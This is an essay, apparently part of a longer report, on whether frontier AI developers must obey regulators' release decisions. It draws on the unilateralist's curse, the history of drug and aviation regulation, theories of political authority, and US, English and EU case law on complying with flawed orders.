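*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner of an auction is the bidder who valued the item most highly, and may well have paid too much. Likewise, the developer that goes ahead when all the others hold back is the one with the lowest estimate of the danger, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low.

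A developer can take this into account. Suppose Larkfield thinks a capability is safe to release, then learns that 4 equally competent developers have studied it and concluded the opposite. If the capability was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studied it, and each of the 5 developers has a 0.1 probability of being wrong in either direction, the odds are 729 to 1 that Larkfield is wrong. Real odds would be far less extreme, because the 4 may have relied on the same flawed benchmark, or held back for commercial reasons and cited safety because it sounded better. But Larkfield should at least find out why they disagree before concluding that they are just more cautious.

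The principle of conformity in the paper's title would make people in this position less willing to act alone. A regulator can reduce the problem without relying on each developer to doubt its own judgement. If a regulator that also errs with probability 0.1 makes one decision for all 5 developers, the probability of a release falls from 0.41 to at most 0.1. This works only for developers under the regulator's authority. If 2 of the 5 are abroad, the probability that at least one of them releases the model is still 0.19.

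Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse. If all 5 developers use the same test and always err together, the probability that at least one releases is 0.1, the same as with one developer. A second opinion from the regulator would also be less useful if the regulator used that test.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who act against prevailing opinion have caused much progress as well as much harm. This is a good reason to be wary of conformity as a general rule, but a weaker one where a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, because the benefits of past dissent mostly came from actions whose failures society could survive.

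Requiring many approvals creates the opposite problem. Suppose a safe model needs the agreement of 5 approvers, and each has an independent 0.1 probability of wrongly rejecting it. The probability that at least one rejects it is again 0.41, so the public loses about two in five safe models even though each approver passes 90% of them.

If the 5 approvers decided by majority vote instead, they would wrongly block less than 1% of safe models and, assuming each approver also misses a dangerous model with probability 0.1, wrongly release less than 1% of dangerous ones. Separate vetoes would almost never let a dangerous model through, but with 10 dangerous models in 100, the extra safety would outweigh the lost products only if H exceeded about 420D. Multiple vetoes therefore make sense almost only for possible catastrophes. A developer that has to satisfy its own board, an auditor and several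 governments could reasonably ask whether each of them needs a veto.

### How developers and regulators go wrong

A developer has better access to its product than anyone else, but it may not use that access to look for danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, gives the example of S.E. Massengill, an American drug company that produced a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug in 1937. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a deadly chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. An American Medical Association laboratory ran the first toxicity tests, but only after doctors had reported deaths.

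Frontier developers today do far more testing than Massengill did, and some restrain themselves without being told to, as Anthropic did when it first limited access to Mythos. But *Certified Safe* gives reasons to expect developers to underestimate danger. Competition encourages them to cut corners, and they receive most of the profits while the risks fall on everyone. A developer that waits for more evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't, so honest executives can accept risks that they would have rejected without competitors.

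Regulators have different incentives. If an official approves a drug that kills people, newspapers report the deaths and Congress holds hearings. If she rejects one that would have saved lives, the people who die usually never know that it could have helped them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), traces much of the influence of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its reputation for protecting patients. An agency that depends on such a reputation has good reason to fear approving a dangerous drug more than delaying a useful one.

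Regulators' caution has sometimes been right. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and thousands of affected children were born in other countries. *Certified Safe* cites an official count of 17 in the United States, where the company had distributed the drug for trials. Kelsey recognised how little the manufacturer's evidence showed, even though the manufacturer knew more about thalidomide than she did.

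Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked and by giving the FDA 180 days to review an application instead of 60. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and estimated that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But the number had started to fall before 1962, so the law probably wasn't the only cause.

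Whether the FDA is too cautious also depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) presents a calculation much like the one with H and D. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that a useless drug works. The best level for pancreatic cancer came out at around 24% to 28%, because the disease is so deadly and has so few treatments. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly on average, the best level was slightly below 2.5%. By this calculation, the conventional standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and a little too lax for prostate cancer. A regulator that applied a single risk threshold to every AI model, whatever the model's benefits, could likewise be too strict with some models and too lax with others.

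Pressure to hurry produces errors in the other direction. Since the 1990s, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, worked to deadlines for reviewing their drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a rushed regulator may lose much of the accuracy that justified letting it decide.

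A regulator can also come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call capture. *Certified Safe* bases its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and notes that only two people had died in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful late in development, and the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not have full information about the change. The FAA made the final decision, but it relied on Boeing's judgement for the most important part of the assessment.

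AI agencies are likely to face the same difficulty, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. But favourable treatment of large companies doesn't prove capture. Carpenter argues in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that an honest drug regulator may still approve products from early or familiar companies faster, because patients with no existing treatment demand quick decisions and reviewers have more experience of those companies' work. A critic alleging capture would need to show that the agency accepted weaker safety evidence from the companies it favoured.

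Whether a developer or a regulator judges risk more reliably depends on the question. The evidence favours the developer on technical details it has investigated, and the regulator on dangers the developer has a financial reason not to look for, provided the regulator can run its own tests. The disputed Fable 5 jailbreak involved both kinds of question, which is partly why outsiders found it so hard to tell who was right.

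### How well drug approval fits frontier AI

*Certified Safe* proposes an approval process that covers the whole life of a model. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training began. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. This procedure makes good use of what each side knows, because the developer helps to design the tests and the regulator decides what they have to prove. The regulator makes that decision before either side has seen the final results and has a reason to change the standard.

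The proposal also states that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them. Developers might use a model internally without permission, and a threshold based on computing power might cover harmless models. These are serious gaps. A regulator with an unreliable test may block harmless models and release dangerous ones, even if its staff are impartial and highly skilled.

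In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell found several weaknesses in the comparison between AI and drugs. An AI product is harder to define than a drug. Patients take the same chemical that was tested in the trial, but after a regulator approves a model, its developer can change the safeguards and customers can connect it to new tools. Responsibility is also spread among the companies that train models, adapt them and build services with them. Approval of Larkfield's model may therefore reveal little about a product that another company builds from it.

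They also point out that the risks may spread beyond the user. Drug regulators can usually weigh harm and benefit for the same group of patients, but someone who never uses an AI model may be harmed by an attack the model made possible. The probability of harm may also be unknown. A trial with 3,000 patients shows roughly how often a common side effect occurs, but no comparable trial can show how often a new model will contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened. In the worked example, this would mean not knowing whether 10 models in 100 were dangerous, or 1, or none.

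Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple form of approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly, though better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could improve the fit. Their conclusion gives reason to doubt that a future AI agency would be as accurate as the FDA. It doesn't show that developers would judge the risk better, because a developer faces most of the same uncertainty about how strangers will use its model.

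Regulators also find it hard to learn from the products they block. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, patients eventually fall ill and doctors report it, but if it blocks a safe one, researchers can discover the mistake only if another country approves the drug and keeps good records. For AI, a limited release can provide some of the missing evidence. If 200 vetted companies use a model for two months, the regulator can learn how useful it is and how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate work, which helps in estimating D. It will learn much less about H, because the people most likely to misuse the model won't be among its users.

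## What developers owe to the people they put at risk

Even if Larkfield judges the danger of its models better than the licensing agency does, it may still have a duty to obey the agency, because other people bear the risk and may object to Larkfield alone deciding how much they should bear. Several arguments for authority start from this objection rather than from the regulator's expertise. If these arguments work, a mistaken decision can bind even a developer who recognizes the mistake.

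### Judging one's own case

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) imagines people living without a government, each deciding for himself whether his neighbours have wronged him. Locke thought self-love would make them partial, so they needed a common judge. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, quotes his description of the remedy, in which private judgement gives way and "the community comes to be umpire". Applied to a frontier model, the argument runs like this:

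1. Releasing the model exposes people to a risk they have not accepted.
2. Larkfield and those people may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.
3. Nobody may settle a dispute with others by their own judgement alone when an impartial judge is available.
4. Larkfield must therefore accept an impartial judge's decision about the risk.

The victims of a cyberattack may never have used Larkfield's model, so Larkfield cannot justify the risk to them by saying that its customers accepted it in the terms of use. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which is mainly about using AI to govern people, points out that users have no authority to accept burdens on other people's behalf.

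The ban on judging one's own case is easier to attack. If it rests on bias, as it does for Locke, a developer could try to remove the bias, perhaps by becoming a charity and paying its staff fixed salaries. Immanuel Kant's version does not depend on bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), Kant thought that people who can't avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and live under common laws. Arthur Ripstein, a modern interpreter of Kant, stresses that even well-meaning people disagree about what justice requires, and that none of them is entitled to impose their own view on the rest. Even if Larkfield's motives were pure, it would still be choosing how much risk strangers have to live with.

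The rule is plausible for large, one-sided risks, but not for minor ones such as a chatbot recommending a bad restaurant. Drivers expose pedestrians to some risk every morning without asking them, but they follow traffic laws that the community made, and most pedestrians impose similar risks when they drive or take a taxi. A nurse whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted attack never exposed Larkfield to anything comparable.

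The argument also restricts who can be the judge. Larkfield can't satisfy it by hiring a lenient auditor, because picking a friendly judge amounts to judging one's own case. A government that is already fighting the developer isn't impartial either. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon when the order against Fable 5 arrived. That doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but an independent agency would have had a better claim to impartiality than a member of the cabinet.

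### The democratic argument

An impartial judge could be an arbitrator or a panel of scientists. Democratic theorists prefer a procedure that gives citizens an equal say, and a simple version of their argument has five steps:

1. Citizens will go on disagreeing about how much risk from AI is acceptable, but they need a common rule.
2. A democratic decision gives each of them an equal say in that rule.
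3. A developer that overrides the decision treats its own judgement as superior to that of its equals.
4. Nobody is entitled to treat their equals in this way.
5. The developer must therefore comply, even if the decision is mistaken.

Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting on these grounds. In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron (1999) presents legislation as claiming authority while acknowledging that people still disagree. Weck (2011), in *Two Moral Task Accounts of Democratic Authority*, quotes him as adding that the problems a vote settles are important on anyone's account. Larkfield might answer that respecting people means reaching the right result, such as giving hospitals a tool they need to defend themselves. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, reports that Waldron replied to a similar argument by saying that people also disagree about which results are respectful. Building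 one view into the procedure would fail to respect anyone who holds another.

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano (2011) starts from people's interest in being treated as equals. Because people are fallible and biased towards their own concerns, even a fair decision by one person can look like contempt to another. Christiano argues that a society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. An equal vote meets this requirement, but a developer's private decision does not, even if it weighs everyone's interests perfectly.

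The step about treating one's own judgement as superior faces serious objections. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) argues that on almost any topic some people do have better judgement than others, and that saying so need not be wrong. Viehoff denies that disobedience involves any claim to special status. If Larkfield releases its model, its reason is that the model is safe, not that Larkfield thinks so. If the model turns out to be dangerous, Larkfield's belief that it was safe was no reason to release it. So Larkfield doesn't give its own opinion an authority that it denies to the voters' opinions.

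Viehoff also doubts that respecting people's judgement requires obeying it, since a citizen can respect others' judgement by protecting their freedom to argue and vote. He adds that by obeying, each person gives up much control over their own life in return for a tiny share of control over everybody else's. This last point is weaker in Larkfield's case, because a release mostly affects other people's lives.

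Viehoff then rebuilds the democratic argument around power. He argues that fellow citizens should not settle common questions with advantages that only a few of them have, just as spouses who see each other as equals don't settle disputes by pointing out which of them earns more. In his example, a tax code would be slightly better if it exempted one particular taxpayer. If only results mattered, she should bring about the better scheme on her own by not paying. But she would then be using a power over the common rules that the others lack.

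Viehoff mentions in passing that some corporate leaders may have this kind of unusual power. Frontier developers are a clear case, because a handful of companies can change the risks everyone lives with in ways nobody else can reverse. On this version of the argument, Larkfield can wrong its fellow citizens by using its position to decide for them, even if it is right about the model and sincerely modest about its judgement.

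Even Christiano, who defends democratic authority, thinks it lapses when a law clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, or when the same group almost never gets its way. He thinks other unjust laws still bind. On his view, Larkfield would have no duty to obey a law against models that criticise the government, but it would have to obey one based on an overestimate of the risk of cyberattacks. Losing one vote in Congress would hardly show that AI companies almost never get their way.

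### Estlund's minimum of competence

Like Darwall, David Estlund denies that expertise alone gives anyone a right to rule. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, puts the objection to rule by experts as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" But he also points out that if fairness were all that mattered, tossing a coin would be as good as voting. His model is the jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner he believes to be innocent, because trials have some tendency to reach the right verdict. If juries convicted people at random, the jailer would have little reason to respect them. Estlund argues as follows:

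1. Democratic procedures make better decisions than chance would, in a way that every reasonable point of view can accept.
2. It would therefore be wrong to refuse to consent to their authority.
3. People who wrongly refuse consent have the same duties as if they had given it.
4. Democratic decisions therefore bind people who never consented, within limits, even when the decisions are mistaken.

Estlund's standard is much easier for a regulator to meet than Raz's. The regulator in the worked example above did far better than chance, even though the developer was right in most of their disputes. If Estlund's standard applies to agencies as well as legislatures, that record could be good enough to make even the regulator's mistaken decisions binding.

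Treating a wrongful refusal as consent is the strangest step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that whatever makes the refusal wrong may create the duty directly, which would make consent unnecessary. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that the theory would bind people to expert procedures instead of democratic ones, since experts are better at solving the problems that make refusal wrong. This is a serious objection for AI safety, where a panel of specialists might well outperform Congress. Estlund would answer that reasonable people must also be able to accept the experts as experts. That answer is somewhat persuasive here, because people dispute who the experts on AI risk are, and many of the best-qualified candidates work for developers.

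### How much authority reaches an agency

Legislatures rely on agencies to test models. Suppose Congress forbids the release of any model if more than one in 1,000 serious attempts to misuse it succeeds, and creates an agency to measure the rate. If the agency refuses a licence because it found a rate of three in 1,000, it is applying a limit that elected representatives chose. The measurement may be wrong, but Congress knew that tests sometimes are. If the agency refuses a licence to a model that meets the limit because it considers the limit too lax, it has replaced Congress's choice with its own, and Larkfield can disagree without putting its judgment above the voters'. A statute that forbids only "unreasonable risk" falls between these cases, because it leaves the agency to decide most of what counts as unreasonable.

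Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a similar division of labour. They argue that many choices about AI, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of innovation, are choices about values that belong to democratically accountable public bodies. Governments would set the outcomes they require, and developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and audits. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a scheme might well cover. The proposal would take the choice of values away from companies like his, but only if governments defined the outcomes precisely. One outcome the paper gives as an example is a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars, which would leave a private regulator competing for customers to decide what "reasonably" meant.

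Philosophical work that applies theories of authority to AI mostly concerns AI used to govern people, for example in content moderation, and rarely addresses regulators governing AI developers. Some of its standards still apply to that case. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) holds that power must serve the right purposes, follow the right procedures and be in the right hands, and that authority over an important institution should come from the people it serves. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* adds that those people are entitled to the information they need to check whether a power meets such standards.

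The unpublished US framework does badly on this test, because voters don't know its threshold. It also doesn't meet Christiano's requirement that people be able to see they are being treated as equals. Both ideas would allow some secrecy. Congress could publish the level of danger at which a model has to wait, so that voters would know what their representatives had chosen, and let the NSA classify the test questions.

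A single official's order can also have some democratic backing. Congress passed the export-control laws, and voters elected the president whose commerce secretary signed the letter about Fable 5. No private approver has as much democratic backing. But neither Congress nor the voters had decided how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be before the public can use it. Voters could later punish the president for a bad decision, but only if they knew the standard and the evidence, which the government did not publish. Viehoff doesn't settle how even elected representatives' extra power is compatible with equality among citizens, so his theory offers little support for an appointed official's power.

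The Cato Institute, despite its dislike of licensing, wants Congress to create a regime that applies only to significant risks and puts regulators under constitutional checks. Regulators and developers both have reason to want such a statute. It would give the regulator a stronger claim to obedience even when the regulator is mistaken, and it would give developers a way to tell when the regulator had exceeded its mandate.

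### When the legislature has set no standard

Congress has not said how dangerous a frontier model may be. A developer could take this silence as permission and argue that an official who blocks a release is the one overriding democracy. Whether that is right depends on why the legislature is silent. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky deployments, but the final law left it out. Dropping the ban comes close to a decision to allow such releases, or at least not to forbid them. If a legislature has never voted on the question, it hasn't decided anything, and a developer that releases its model acts lawfully but on its own judgement.

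The argument against judging one's own case still applies to Larkfield. If Kant was right that people have a duty to create a common legal order, Larkfield owes the people it puts at risk some support for a fair public process, and should not lobby to prevent one. Until such a process exists, it has good reason to let someone impartial check its conclusions. But none of this gives it a duty to obey whichever official intervenes first.

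*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about the threat. The argument relies partly on states' duty to protect the right to life. If the argument is correct, a legislature that does nothing is failing in its duty. But the obligation falls on the state as a whole, and doesn't by itself give any one official the power to choose a standard alone. The danger may justify an official in using an old power to stop an apparent catastrophe. But if the danger turns out to be small, the official can't defend the decision by citing a public choice about risk, as an agency applying a statutory standard could.

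### Whether the developer has agreed

Consent would be a simpler basis for authority:

1. A company that freely agrees to accept a body's decisions has a duty to accept them, including the mistaken ones.
2. Larkfield freely agreed to accept the regulator's decisions.
3. Larkfield therefore has a duty to accept them.

Almost everything depends on whether Larkfield agreed. Locke thought that people consent to a government's rule merely by being in its territory. David Hume replied that this was like saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to obey the captain because he doesn't jump into the sea. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* explains that Simmons, a philosopher, took consent to be a deliberate, voluntary act that people understand as changing the rights of those involved. Estlund likewise holds that nobody can consent unintentionally. By these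 standards, a company doesn't consent just by doing business in a country, though it might by doing something more specific.

A company that applies for a licence asks the agency for a decision but doesn't promise to accept it. Where the law forbids release without a licence, applying is the only lawful way to release a model, and a company can apply while saying that the requirement is unjust. A company that joins an optional review, however, owes what it agreed to. If Larkfield agrees in writing to hold back its model for 30 days while officials test it, it owes them those 30 days, but it hasn't consented to a refusal unless it also agreed to accept one.

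Signing an accord is clear consent, but only to what the text contains. A company that signed the White House accord would break its word if it never hired an auditor, but not if it rejected a government request to withdraw a model, because the accord gives nobody the power to order a withdrawal.

Pressure can also weaken a promise. Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for future models while the government still had Fable 5 under export controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people now think an agreement made at the point of a sword creates a moral obligation. Export controls are much milder than a threat of violence, and companies often settle with regulators under pressure, so Anthropic's commitments probably have some moral force, though less than they would have if it had been free to refuse.

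A developer that publicly calls for regulation is trying to persuade lawmakers, not to give anyone a right, so the call isn't consent. But it does make some later objections harder to sustain. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic could hardly object to the June order without explaining how it differed from the power he wanted. If Congress had created exactly the process he asked for, the company could still have disputed the finding, but it could not very credibly have called the process unfair.

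Consent between a developer and a regulator, even when real, does not include the people at risk. A developer and a friendly official could freely agree on weak safeguards, but that would not make the safeguards acceptable to a hospital that had no part in the agreement.

### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. For AI developers, the argument would be:

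1. Other developers accept delays and testing costs under common rules.
2. Larkfield benefits from their restraint, for example because fewer disasters keep the public willing to use AI.
3. Those who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme have a duty to bear their share of its burdens.
4. Larkfield must therefore accept its own delays, even when it thinks a particular one is mistaken.

Robert Nozick attacked the idea that benefits alone create such a duty. He imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign each resident a day to run it. A resident who has occasionally enjoyed the broadcasts, but never agreed to take part, surely doesn't owe them a day's work. Simmons distinguished between receiving benefits and accepting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes a dissenter who accepts a benefit by going out of his way to fetch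 water from a public well. People who enjoy safer streets because of the police merely receive a benefit, since they can't easily avoid it.

Like safer streets, public trust in AI benefits Larkfield whether it wants the benefit or not. Penrose argues in *Fairness and political obligation* (2004) that Simmons's test for accepting a benefit is too restrictive. George Klosko, another defender of fair play, thinks that unavoidable benefits can create duties if they are indispensable, worth the burden of providing them and fairly shared.

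Larkfield may pass even Simmons's stricter test. If it advertises its licence to nervous customers, or asks the government for intelligence about hackers to improve its safeguards, it is actively taking a benefit. Simmons also required people to understand that the benefit comes from others' cooperation, and thought most citizens see public services as something they buy with their taxes. Larkfield may meet this condition even if it paid for its licence, since it knows that the licence is valuable partly because its rivals follow the same rules.

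Fair play supports rules that apply to everyone much better than orders to one company. The order against Fable 5 did not cover comparable models, so few rivals were making sacrifices that Anthropic could take advantage of. A developer also owes the duty of fair play to the competitors who wait, not to the public. If those competitors stopped waiting, the duty would disappear, however dangerous Larkfield's model was.

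Sceptics draw a broader conclusion from these failures. *Obligation, political* (Simmons, 2019) describes them as denying that all or most citizens have political obligations, even in decent states. On this view, Larkfield would still have an ordinary moral duty not to endanger people, but with no common judge to obey, it would have to decide for itself what that duty required.

### People abroad

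Suppose a US agency approves Larkfield's model, and the most likely victims of its misuse are hospitals in Kenya. Kenyans had no say in the decision, and if the agency counted only the benefits to Americans, it didn't judge impartially between Larkfield and the hospitals. Larkfield therefore can't tell the Kenyans that its regulator has settled how much risk they must accept. It is still free to add safeguards or delay deployment to protect them.

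Christiano's theory explains why foreigners don't simply get a vote. He thinks an equal say clearly suits people who live in what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with everyone else's. Most modern states come close to this because their citizens depend on the same laws, courts and schools. People in different countries usually have less at stake together. Christiano still thinks Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans ought to have some say in what happens in the United States. For now he would give it to them through negotiations between governments, provided the governments represent their people and don't exploit each other's weakness.

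A model that could help someone start a pandemic would give people everywhere a large stake in the decision whether to deploy it, even if they shared little else. Christiano says that a common world is enough to justify democratic decision-making but not necessary for it, so his theory allows for a joint decision about such a model. He calls his views on fair negotiation speculative, though, and was not writing about AI.

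Foreigners can also suffer when regulators are too cautious. The June order cut off security teams abroad that were using Fable 5 to repair their software and had no vote in the United States. Their complaint against the US government was reasonable, but it didn't make Anthropic their representative. An American developer in that position can argue their case to officials, but it still owes it to its fellow citizens to comply.

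Developers face the reverse problem when a foreign regulator stops them. Larkfield has no vote in Europe, but Christiano thinks outsiders have a duty to respect the decisions of a reasonably democratic society, because those decisions reflect its members' interests. By that reasoning, Larkfield would have a duty to respect a European order to withdraw the model, at least over access in Europe. In 2011 Christiano thought the European Union was clearly not yet democratic, which would make this duty weaker under his own theory. However, an elected parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act.

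Simmons asks why a general duty to support just institutions should tie people to their own state's institutions when another country's may be better. A common answer is that people who live close together affect each other most, so they have the greatest need for common rules. This answer works well for traffic and property, but less well for a model that people use worldwide.

Hadfield and Clark suggest that private regulators could work in many countries at once, with each government setting its own requirements and some recognising each other's tests. Kenya could then set conditions for any model sold to Kenyans, but it couldn't protect its hospitals from someone who used the model in a country with weaker rules.

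## Whether a flawed order must be obeyed until it is set aside

The arguments for obeying a regulator assume that it had the power to decide and used that power properly. American law usually requires a developer that disputes either point to obey the order until a court sets it aside. English law gives the developer somewhat more freedom to disobey, and EU law gives it very little.

### Four kinds of defect

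Suppose Congress lets an agency block models that make serious cyberattacks much easier, and the agency blocks Larkfield's new model. The agency may have made a mistake within its powers by overestimating how much the model helps attackers. It may have exceeded its powers, for example by blocking the model for writing political satire. It may have followed an unfair procedure, such as refusing to let Larkfield see the test results. Or it may have had an improper motive, if the official in charge wanted to punish Larkfield for criticising the president.

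An order is still legally binding when the agency's conclusion is wrong. Like moral authority, a legal power to decide has to cover some mistakes, so Larkfield can ask for a review but has to keep the model offline in the meantime. A court can set the order aside because of an unfair procedure or an improper motive, but in the United States neither flaw usually frees Larkfield from the order before then. Larkfield has the best case for being freed at once if the agency exceeded its powers, because an official with no power over a subject is legally in much the same position as a stranger. Even that argument often fails, since somebody has to decide whether the agency had the power.

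One fault can also belong to several categories. An official who blocks a model out of spite uses the power for a purpose Congress never approved, so Larkfield could argue both that the official had a bad motive and that he exceeded his powers.

### Obeying first in American law

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Poulos v. New Hampshire* (1953), a Jehovah's Witness named Poulos had applied to hold two services in a public park. The city council refused more than seven weeks before the first service. Poulos held the services anyway, and a court fined him $20. New Hampshire's courts found the refusal arbitrary and unreasonable, but they upheld the conviction because he should have asked a court to review the refusal instead of going ahead.

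The Supreme Court affirmed the conviction. It accepted that correcting an arbitrary refusal through the courts is slow and expensive, but thought that letting people run businesses, put up buildings or store explosives without the required permits could endanger the public. Of these examples, storing explosives is the most like deploying a frontier model, because strangers may be hurt before a court decides whether the permit should have been granted.

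The state's courts interpreted the ordinance as requiring the council to grant the licence, so the refusal was outside the council's powers and not just a misjudgment. Poulos still had no defence. The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that the Constitution allows a state to rule out this defence, and it accepted in a footnote that an unlawful refusal may be a complete defence in some states. Congress could therefore choose either rule for frontier models, and a licensing statute that didn't address the question would leave developers unsure which rule applied.

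The outcome can be different when the licensing law itself is invalid. On Good Friday 1963, three ministers led 52 people from a church in Birmingham, Alabama, to protest against racial discrimination. A city ordinance required a permit, which the city's commissioners could refuse on grounds such as "decency" or "morals". In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of one of the ministers, Fred Shuttlesworth, who had been sentenced to 90 days' hard labour. The ordinance gave officials almost unlimited power over public protest, and the Court held that a person faced with such a law "may ignore it".

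The Court had already reached the opposite result about the same march in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). Two days before Good Friday, city officials had obtained an injunction from a state judge against marching without a permit. According to the encyclopedia article *Walker v. Birmingham*, the judge issued it without hearing the other side. Eight ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., disobeyed it without first asking him to lift it. By five votes to four, the Court upheld their punishment of five days in jail and a $50 fine. The majority accepted that the injunction's breadth and vagueness raised serious constitutional questions, but held that the ministers should have raised them in the Alabama courts before marching. Under the two decisions, marchers could disobey an invalid ordinance but not a judge's order to comply with it.

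The U.S. Supreme Court left room for exceptions. It stressed that the injunction was not "transparently invalid" and said that the case would have looked quite different if the ministers had challenged the order and met with delay.

An agency's order isn't an injunction, so Larkfield would not be in contempt of court merely for ignoring it. But if the agency persuaded a judge to order Larkfield to comply, Larkfield would be in the ministers' position and could be punished for disobeying even if it had a good argument about the agency's powers.

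Larkfield also couldn't safely rely on Shuttlesworth's case, because it concerned protest and courts have not settled how far the constitutional protection of speech covers releasing an AI model. The exception for invalid laws does extend beyond speech. In *Royall v. Virginia* (1886), a lawyer had practised without a licence after officials refused his payment under an unconstitutional statute, and the Supreme Court held that Virginia could not punish him. Larkfield would need to show a similar flaw in the statute. If the statute were valid and only the regulator's decision were wrong, Larkfield would be in the same position as Poulos.

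### England and the European Union

English law is more willing to let people disobey an order and then challenge its validity as a defence. In *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998), a magistrate had fined a passenger £10 for smoking on a train. Boddington argued that the railway could regulate smoking but not ban it in every carriage. The House of Lords held that he could use this argument as a defence. He still lost because they found the ban lawful, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the case.

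Lord Irvine, the Lord Chancellor, explained that courts presume an official act is lawful until someone proves otherwise, but once it is proved unlawful, they treat it as never having had any legal effect. This applies to acts done unfairly or in bad faith as well as those plainly outside an official's powers. An honest overestimate of the risk would not normally make an order unlawful. On this approach, Larkfield could ignore an unlawful order, wait for a prosecution and prove the defect at trial. It would have the burden of proof, and it would be guilty if it had misunderstood the law.

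Larkfield would have less freedom if the order named it and came with a right of appeal. The smoking ban applied to everyone, and a passenger might have learned of it only after boarding the train. Lord Irvine contrasted this with *R v Wicks*, in which a planning authority had ordered one man to remove the top of a building. The man appealed under the planning legislation, lost and still didn't comply. When the authority prosecuted him, the courts refused to hear his argument that it had acted in bad faith, because the legislation had given him a proper opportunity to challenge the order earlier.

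The EU's Court of Justice presumes that acts of EU institutions are lawful and gives them effect until the institution withdraws them or a court annuls them. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), the court recognised a very narrow exception for defects so grave and obvious that they can't be tolerated. The Commission had fined a group of plastics producers without properly authenticating its decision. The court annulled the decision but refused to treat it as if it had never existed.

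If the Commission told Larkfield to withdraw a model under the AI Act, Larkfield would have to comply or risk a fine while it sued, because suing would not automatically suspend the measure. Larkfield would normally have two months to sue, and if it missed the deadline, it generally couldn't raise the same objections in a later dispute.

### For and against obeying first

A company that wants to ignore an order can usually find a lawyer who will say the order is void. If a lawyer's opinion were enough to excuse disobedience, regulators could stop only the developers that already agreed with them. In the case of the Birmingham ministers, the majority wrote that "no man can be judge in his own case". Locke gives the same reason for having a government. The principle applies to legal opinions as much as to estimates of risk, and perhaps more, because Larkfield can choose its law firm.

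Other people also need to know whether an order is binding. A hospital deciding whether to connect Larkfield's model to its computers can look up whether the agency has blocked the model, but it can't easily work out whether the agency had the power to do so. And if Larkfield releases the model's files and then loses in court, it can't get them back.

If an order must be obeyed until it is set aside, an unlawful one may do all its harm before anyone reviews it. Poulos had more than seven weeks between the refusal and his first service, but the Birmingham ministers had only two days, and a court victory that summer would have come too late for their Good Friday march. An official who expects to lose in court can therefore still seriously harm a frontier developer by issuing the order and letting the case run.

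The developer may also have to bear the loss from obeying an order that is later found unlawful. Lord Irvine discussed an earlier case in which the British government had asked for an injunction to make a drug company, Hoffmann-La Roche, keep to the prices set by an order. The company argued that the order was unlawful. The House of Lords ruled that the government could have its injunction without promising to compensate the company if the company turned out to be right.

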